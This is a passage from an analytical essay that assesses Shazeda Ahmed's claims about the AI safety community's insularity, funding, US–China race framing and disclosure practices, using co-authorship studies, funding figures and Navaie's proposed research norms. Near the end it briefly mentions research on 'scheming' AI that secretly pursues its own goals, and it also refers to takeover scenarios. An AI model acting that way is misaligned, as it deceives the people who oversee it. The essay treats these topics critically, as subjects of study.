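The fellows' articles are better evidence than Tarbell's recruiting methods. The Washington Examiner, a conservative outlet critical of the program, reviewed articles by the 2025 fellows and found that AI safety and regulation were among the most frequent topics. But its examples also include deepfakes, bigotry in AI models, the energy use of data centers, and chatbots that could encourage self-harm, which are the kind of present-day harms Ahmed thinks receive too little attention. The Examiner did not compare these articles with what other reporters at the same newsrooms wrote about AI, so its review cannot show whether the fellowship changed the coverage. Tani, who has doubts about the arrangement, notes that fellows have produced scoops, including stories critical of both Anthropic and OpenAI.

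Other funders with a stake in the debate also pay for journalism. OpenAI is spending another $10 million, half of it in credits for its own products, on a program that places AI fellows in local news organizations (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships*). The Pulitzer Center runs a fellowship whose priorities are close to Ahmed's. In *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows*, the center introduces nine journalists who will investigate AI's current effects on their communities, and it accuses large technology companies of promoting "extinction narratives". Each fellow must also plan how to get the findings to people who can use them, including policymakers. If paying reporters who share a funder's concerns amounts to laundering an ideology, the charge would apply to the Pulitzer Center's program too.

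Ahmed's other example is TIME magazine's list of the 100 most influential people in AI. She told UCLA DataX that about a fifth of the people on it in recent years come from AI safety, and that a non-expert reader might take their views for the consensus of the field. She said her co-author Klaudia Jaźwińska increasingly considers this a distortion. The share depends on who counts as coming from AI safety, the boundary problem Frazier raised about the 2024 paper. The list also measures influence, not agreement among experts, so if the community is as influential as Ahmed and her co-authors argue, many of its members should appear on it.

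Metcalf, who co-edited the journal issue that included Ahmed's paper, told Hendrix that effective altruist and longtermist nonprofits spend $10 million a year on congressional fellowships. He asked how many other views might be heard without that money. Tani recounts a 2023 Politico report that one such program, the Horizon Institute for Public Service, had funded fellows who worked on AI in the offices of Democratic senators, and that Open Philanthropy had in effect created the institute. These fellowships bear more directly on Ahmed's argument about policymakers' time than newspaper articles do, because congressional staff help decide what a senator works on. A fellow's presence in an office is evidence of access, but to show influence, someone would have to trace a particular bill or hearing to the fellow's work.

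### The race with China

Ahmed told UCLA DataX that Silicon Valley and the US government have promoted the idea of an AI arms race with China for about the past ten years. The metaphor implies that one country will win, supply most of the world with AI and thereby shape its values.

She sees a precedent in the 1980s, when Japan planned a large AI program to make up for a shrinking workforce and help care for its elderly. By her account, people in the US military and at Stanford presented this as a plan to take over the world with military AI, although there was little evidence for it. The alarm helped raise money for AI at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. An "AI winter", a slump in funding and development, soon followed, and people then forgot the episode for decades. The precedent is a good reason to ask who benefits from talk of a race, but it does not show that the current story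 is false, because Japan's intentions in the 1980s are not evidence of China's intentions now.

When Ahmed asks people in China whether they feel they are in an arms race with the United States, they often say no. She finds them more concerned about graduates who cannot find jobs and about how to regulate AI. Her interviews about the social credit system are a reason to take such reports seriously. But a government can compete with another over chips and weapons even if most of its citizens are concerned with other things.

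Ahmed connects AI safety to the race through what she calls "technological jingoism", the habit of treating questions about technology, society and the economy as matters of national security. She told Overthink in 2024 that people in AI safety were "fully bought into the jingoism". She said they would argue that even if AGI turned out badly, it would be better for it to come from the United States than from China, which would make everyone authoritarian. She objected that this ignores authoritarian tendencies within democracies. The notes to her interview on Computer Says Maybe make the stronger claim that much of AI safety is "rooted in American anti-China sentiment".

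Some people in the community do argue this way, but many prominent ones argue the opposite. Nate Soares, who believes that superintelligent AI could kill everyone, told a Carnegie Endowment podcast that he wants the United States, China and other countries to stop it together. 80,000 Hours devoted a podcast episode, *Sihao Huang on the risk that US–China AI competition leads to war*, to the dangers of competition and the importance of cooperation. In Carnegie Council's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), two members of Concordia AI discuss how the countries could agree on common standards. The community's founding ideas do not depend on China either, since Bostrom's paperclip machine would be just as dangerous whichever country built it.

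Opponents of regulation also use the race story against safety advocates. The host of The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* (2026) complains that "but China" ends about half of all American arguments over AI policy: when someone proposes a duty or a pause, someone else replies that China will never slow down. On this point Ahmed and many safety advocates have the same opponent. She told Hendrix something similar, that technology companies like to play on the fear of losing American dominance so that the government will listen to their ideas about regulation.

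A more accurate criticism would be that the community helped to start a race it did not want. Some of its own members, interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), listed support for the leading AGI companies, and the resulting race dynamics, among the movement's mistakes, though the interviewer warned that the sample was not necessarily representative. This criticism holds if people who feared AGI gave money, talent or credibility to the companies trying to build it, even if none of them were hostile to China.

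### What people with short timelines would say

Ahmed told Overthink in 2024 that some people expected either disaster or utopia from AGI within three to five years. She wondered what they would say when the time came, and whether there would be "some new excuse for why this didn't all shake out". Their deadlines fall between 2027 and 2029, counting from the interview, so in December 2026 it is too early to say they were wrong.

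Not everyone in the community had such short timelines. The FTX Future Fund thought AGI unlikely even by 2043, so its forecast would still stand if AGI had not arrived by the end of 2029. By contrast, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted in 2025 that by 2026 or 2027 a model would be able to do everything a human could, at the level of a Nobel laureate in many fields. In early 2026, the journalist Zanny Minton Beddoes asked him whether he stood by this, in a conversation recorded in *The Day After AGI* (2026). He replied that exact timing is always hard to know, but he did not withdraw the forecast.

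Progress since 2024 has been very fast, especially in mathematics and programming, which makes short timelines look less eccentric than they did when Ahmed asked her question. But AI does not yet meet Altman's definition of AGI, which is outperforming people at every economically valuable task. Depending on the definition, someone could announce that AGI has already arrived or go on denying it for years. Ahmed's question will therefore be easiest to answer for people who said in advance what they would count as AGI. Amodei, for example, made a fairly specific forecast that runs to the end of 2027.

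## Insularity, funding and disclosure: Ahmed's claims and the evidence of 2025 and 2026

Ahmed makes three claims about the AI safety community that other people's data can help to check. The first is that a single way of producing knowledge about AI has come to dominate. She made this claim in the subtitle of her May 2025 talk at Santa Cruz, "AI Safety and the Rise of Epistemic Monoculture". Second, she told UCLA DataX that the belief in AGI as the key to solving all social problems receives "far more funding" than work on everyday harms, and she no longer accepts that AI safety deserves support because it is neglected. Third, she told Hendrix that members sometimes play down their links to effective altruism.

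Ahmed's follow-up study should be relevant to the first claim, since it consists of interviews with community members who work on alignment. The Science & Justice Research Center's notice of her Santa Cruz talk gives only the subject of the interviews. Ahmed told Hendrix in 2024 that she and her colleagues had more pieces coming, and she mentioned "our recent research" to UCLA DataX in 2026, but she didn't report what the alignment researchers had said in either conversation. The available numbers on insularity come from other people.

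### How far apart safety and ethics researchers work

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller studied who writes papers with whom. They started with 102,329 papers presented at twelve AI conferences between 2020 and 2025 and kept the 6,442 that contained at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords and that a language model then judged relevant. They classified papers with only safety keywords as pure safety, those with only ethics keywords as pure ethics, and the remaining tenth or so as mixed. They classified authors the same way and mapped the collaborations of the 4,564 who had at least two papers.

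They found that 83.1% of collaborations stay within one field, compared with the roughly 50% expected if authors picked partners without regard to field. Safety researchers collaborate with other safety specialists 73.5% of the time, and ethics researchers with other ethics specialists 68.2% of the time, so if these figures indicate insularity, AI ethics is nearly as insular as AI safety.

But the 83.1% appears to exclude collaborations involving mixed authors, who make up more than half of the 4,564 authors. The three percentages are exactly consistent if those collaborations are left out. (The total can be higher than the figure for either field because a collaboration between the fields counts once in the total but lowers both fields' figures.) Some mixed authors probably do connect the fields, while others may have used only one keyword from the other field.

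Roytburg and Miller also argue that contact between the fields depends on a few brokers. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest chains of co-authors that link a safety researcher to an ethics researcher. But when Roytburg and Miller randomly shuffled the safety and ethics labels across the same network, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of this dependence comes from the usual pattern of scientific collaboration, in which a few people write with many others. There is better evidence that the two fields are less connected than they would be if the labels were random. Within five steps, 16.9% of safety-ethics pairs are connected, against 21.5% with shuffled labels.

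The study excludes preprints and forum posts, where the community Ahmed describes publishes much of its work. Its "safety" group probably also includes many machine learning researchers who study robustness and have never visited those forums. The study is good evidence that two research fields seldom collaborate, but only indirect evidence about the network in Ahmed's paper.

Researchers in AI ethics and AI safety may work on the same problems even if they work separately. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared the titles and abstracts of 1,770 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences with those of 1,780 safety papers, most of which they gathered from research organizations and individual researchers. They used software to find the main topics, then coded the risks and remedies themselves. Ethics papers dealt more with injustice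 and tangible harms, while safety papers dealt more with anticipating what capable systems might do. Opaque systems, irreproducible results and weak governance were concerns in both sets of papers.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn against "compartmentalized coexistence", in which the two groups attend the same conferences but talk past each other, and each rediscovers what the other already knows. They recommend starting from shared problems. They leave it to anthropologists and sociologists to work out how to connect the communities themselves, and call that work "extremely important". Ahmed's interviews could contribute to it.

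### Disagreement inside the community

For the AI safety community to be a monoculture, its members would have to reason alike as well as be distant from a neighboring field. The evidence that they reason alike is mixed. *Big Picture AI Safety* reports on interviews with 17 AI safety experts, held between March 2023 and February 2024. Seven accepted, to some degree, the standard story in which a misaligned AI takes control, and two explicitly disagreed with it. Seven expected the first human-level AI to resemble current language models, and four leaned the other way. The interviewer found the field more divided than an outsider might infer.

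Yet everyone the interviewer approached already took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously. People can argue at length about how a catastrophe would happen without having to defend the premise that one might. When asked about the movement's mistakes, interviewees commonly cited insularity and too little independent thought.

In her article for Transformer, Celia Ford describes how ideas can go without outside scrutiny. To join the Alignment Forum, researchers must earn "significant trust" from existing members, and working on alignment for a living is not enough. David Krueger, an AI professor, listed the reasons that safety researchers outside academia gave him for not publishing at conferences, including "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." Ford adds that colleagues and funders in the San Francisco area often share houses, friends and romantic partners.

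She also gives mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what the parts of a neural network do, as an example of how a few people's enthusiasm can steer research. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in it "misguided" and attributed the surge to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Researchers in language processing complain that newcomers to the topic reinvent existing methods, which is the problem Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe.

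In the comments at Transformer, one reader replied that most participants in MATS, a program that pairs new safety researchers with mentors, publish at a main conference, and that MATS sponsors NeurIPS, one of the largest. The reader added that the British government's AI Security Institute had offered £15 million in grants and could fund only half the projects it wanted to, and that the people behind "AI 2027", a scenario of very fast progress, had worked closely with those behind "AI as Normal Technology", who expect slower change. Another reader thought the criticism "a few years out of date", because training programs now recruit well beyond effective altruism, and doubted that academia would do better in a fair comparison.

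The conference papers are the strongest item on the list, because reviewers with no connection to the community can reject them. The British grants matter because they let people study alignment without money from effective altruist donors. The popular book and the journalism fellowship on the list spread the community's ideas but bring in little criticism. The co-authorship figures partly support the second reader on academia, at least for ethics researchers.

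### Who pays, and whether AI safety is still neglected

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave more than $205 million to groups "navigating transformative AI" between January 2024 and late 2025, according to Transformer, which discloses the foundation as its main funder. Compact's *Misanthropic Altruism*, an essay hostile to effective altruism, puts the 2025 spending of six grantmakers aligned with the movement at $1.25 billion. These grantmakers support many causes, so the figure is not a total for AI safety. In *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, a defense of the movement, Olvera (2026) credits it with saving about 340,000 lives, mostly those of young children in poor countries.

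Ahmed gave UCLA DataX no figures for her claim. If the money behind AGI includes what companies spend on building it, she is plainly right. If she means grants for AI safety, the comparison requires a total for spending on work on everyday harms, which neither she nor Transformer provides. That total would be hard to compile because law schools, civil rights groups, regulators and companies' own fairness teams all do some of this work, often under other names.

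Roytburg and Miller counted 2,959 pure ethics papers and 2,874 pure safety papers, which does not suggest a large gap in funding. But their selection favors ethics, since two of the twelve conferences specialize in it, and paper counts are a poor substitute for budgets. Safety donors also pay for courses and nonprofits that publish little, while universities pay the salaries of many ethics researchers. Ahmed may well be right about the grants, but her remark is not a measurement of them.

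Whether AI safety is neglected also depends on the comparison. Safety work is still small next to the AI companies. According to Transformer, the computing power to train one leading model in 2025 cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so Coefficient Giving's AI grants over nearly two years might have paid for a single model. But effective altruists use neglectedness to judge how much one more person or dollar would add, and Ahmed has a good case by that measure. Applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years, and getting in is now almost as hard as getting into Harvard, so one more applicant adds much less than when hardly anyone was interested.

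More money may be coming. Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026. Shultz (2026) writes in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad* that the listing made billionaires and multimillionaires of employees who are effective altruists or sympathetic to the movement. If these employees donate to groups that evaluate AI companies, those groups will depend on people who got rich from a company the groups are supposed to judge.

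On the day of the listing, Williams (2026) argued in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that effective altruists are now too entangled with AI companies and too willing to let AI inherit the future. He wants "humanists to take the lead". His complaint differs from Ahmed's because she doubts that the danger is as urgent as the community believes, while his title implies that someone should stop the industry.

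Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, shows how close the funder and the AI company are. He spent nearly seven years at Open Philanthropy, eventually leading a team that examined the beliefs behind its priorities, with a special focus on AI. He then left to help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. He showed his post to the communications staff of both organizations before publishing it, though he said he spoke only for himself.

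An obvious reply to Williams is that safety researchers need to work where the models are. Krueger told Transformer that many researchers feel they must work in industry to study the most advanced systems, although Ford found that some company employees have little more access than academics. Researchers who join companies lose control over what they publish. A former OpenAI employee described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who checked papers for unflattering implications. A former researcher there said it was much easier to get approval for claims about how good AI would be than about its downsides. On this account, ties to companies and donors push research in different directions, since the donors are paying people to look for risks.

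Olvera wrote six weeks before Williams and was answering a broader charge. She says many effective altruists, including some in AI safety, do not believe AI will kill everyone. This fairly answers critics who treat the movement as a single bloc, but it does not address the financial and professional ties that worry Williams.

### Playing down links to effective altruism

When Ahmed first presented the research at Princeton, Molly Crockett, in the audience, pointed out that scientists disclose funding from industries such as tobacco and asked whether the AI safety community had a similar culture of disclosure. Ahmed told Hendrix that she had found the "hard opposite". She and her colleagues had seen people on the forums suggest omitting or playing down a connection to effective altruism. She did not say how many such posts there were or what they were about, so her remark shows that the practice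 exists but not how common it is.

Some effective altruists describe a similar change. *The soul of EA is in trouble*, a post on the movement's forum, reports a "tidal wave" of people who used to call themselves effective altruists and now call themselves only "people working on AI safety". They want to build organizations and political alliances on a scale that does not suit a niche ideology. Another post, *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, says that much of the movement adopted a "PR mentality" after FTX collapsed.

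People have other reasons to drop the label. Forlini's *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (2026) describes the Trump administration's attacks on the movement for promoting AI "doom", which make the name a liability for anyone who hopes to influence Washington. eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) notes that Dario Amodei, widely considered a key figure in the movement's early days, now denies any link to it. An outsider can rarely tell whether someone who drops the label has changed their views or only what they call themselves.

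Disclosure rules work better for money than for beliefs. A grant leaves records, so a journal can require authors to name it and a reader can check. Transformer's note about its main funder is an example of the disclosure Ahmed found missing. A rule that made researchers declare their philosophical commitments would be intrusive and impossible to enforce. Even the tobacco rules only require disclosure of who paid for a study and don't cover its author's views on smoking.

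### What agreement among connected experts is worth

The community could be right about AI even if Ahmed is right on all three points. A belief can still be true when someone picked it up from friends and lives on a grant from a donor who shares it. But shared training and funding affect how much an outsider should infer from agreement among many experts.

A standard formula from statistics shows how large the effect can be. This is an illustration and not an argument that Ahmed makes. Suppose that *n* experts each estimate the same quantity, that their errors are typically the same size, and that the errors of any two experts have a correlation of *r*. Write σ² for the variance of one expert's error, which measures its typical squared size. The error of the group's average then has the variance

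σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

If the experts were independent, *r* would be zero and the average of *m* experts would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two expressions equal gives the number of independent experts who would be as informative as the group:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With 50 experts and a correlation of 0.5, *m* is 50/25.5, or about 1.96, so the fifty are equivalent to about two independent experts. Adding thousands more would barely help, because *m* can't exceed 1/r, which is 2 here. With a correlation of 0.1, the fifty would be equivalent to between eight and nine independent experts. Nobody knows the right value for people who estimate the risks of AI. The formula also concerns correlated errors, not shared opinions, since experts can agree because they are right, as when fifty mathematicians each check a sound proof.

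The same discount applies to the field's critics. Ethics researchers also write mostly with one another, and the contributors to the journal issue that included Ahmed's paper reviewed each other's work. Agreement between the two groups is more informative than agreement among more people in either group. Suppose the fifty experts consist of two groups of 25, with a correlation of 0.5 inside each group and none between them. Their average is then as informative as the average of almost four independent experts, instead of two. By this reasoning, the worries about opaque systems and weak governance that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found in both literatures deserve more confidence than a worry that appears in only one.

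Experiments that outsiders can repeat help even more, because nobody has to rely on the experts' judgment. Ford quotes a paper that compares research on "scheming" AI, systems that secretly pursue goals of their own, with the ape language studies of fifty years ago, in which researchers saw what they hoped to see. The paper notes that a small, overlapping set of people in a tight-knit community writes most of the papers that report such behavior. It treats the risk as serious and therefore calls for stricter tests.

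### A proposed code for alignment research

Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University set out rules for such tests in July 2026. His paper, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes eight principles and builds partly on Ahmed's. Navaie credits her and her co-authors with showing how the community organizes itself and how heavily it relies on trust and reputation, but notes that they set no minimum standards for research, as his principles would.

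The requirements are stricter when more is at stake. Researchers with an early idea need only label their conjectures, keep a list of uncertainties and disclose conflicts of interest. Anyone who claims that a method reduces catastrophic risk must have another team replicate the result or try to break it. If a company uses a claim to justify releasing a system, the research behind that claim must satisfy all eight principles. Researchers may withhold dangerous details, but they must publicly record what kind of material they are withholding and when they will reconsider.

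In a pilot check of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an outside attempt to break its central claim. Nine discussed their limitations seriously. Only one person coded the papers, and with a sample this small, the true share with independent checks could be as high as 28%.

Navaie also scored eight influential papers against the code. All eight got zero for full reporting, which includes naming funders and conflicts of interest. A zero does not necessarily mean that anyone hid a funder, because the same principle also requires authors to report failed experiments and maintain a way to correct errors. Navaie lists independent verification among the practices that scored near zero, but Navaie's table shows partial credit for it in three of the four research areas.

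The code would do the most to address Ahmed's concern about disclosure. It would require authors to report all their funding and any access to models that an outside team would lack. But it covers only research claims, so it would not apply to someone who leaves effective altruism out of a recruitment notice.

It would do less about monoculture. The replication has to come from a separate team, but that team may share the first team's donors, mentors and assumptions, and so could repeat its mistakes. Requiring at least one checker to have a different source of funding would address part of the problem.

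The principles do not address which questions get funded. Navaie suggests that funders reserve 5 to 10% of their safety research budgets for teams with credible plans to refute prominent claims. That money would pay for criticism of AI safety research but not for a study of hiring algorithms. Navaie expects few laboratories to adopt the code on their own, because it would burden them and not their competitors, and so wants conferences and funders to require it. In AI safety, those funders include the donors whose influence worries Ahmed.
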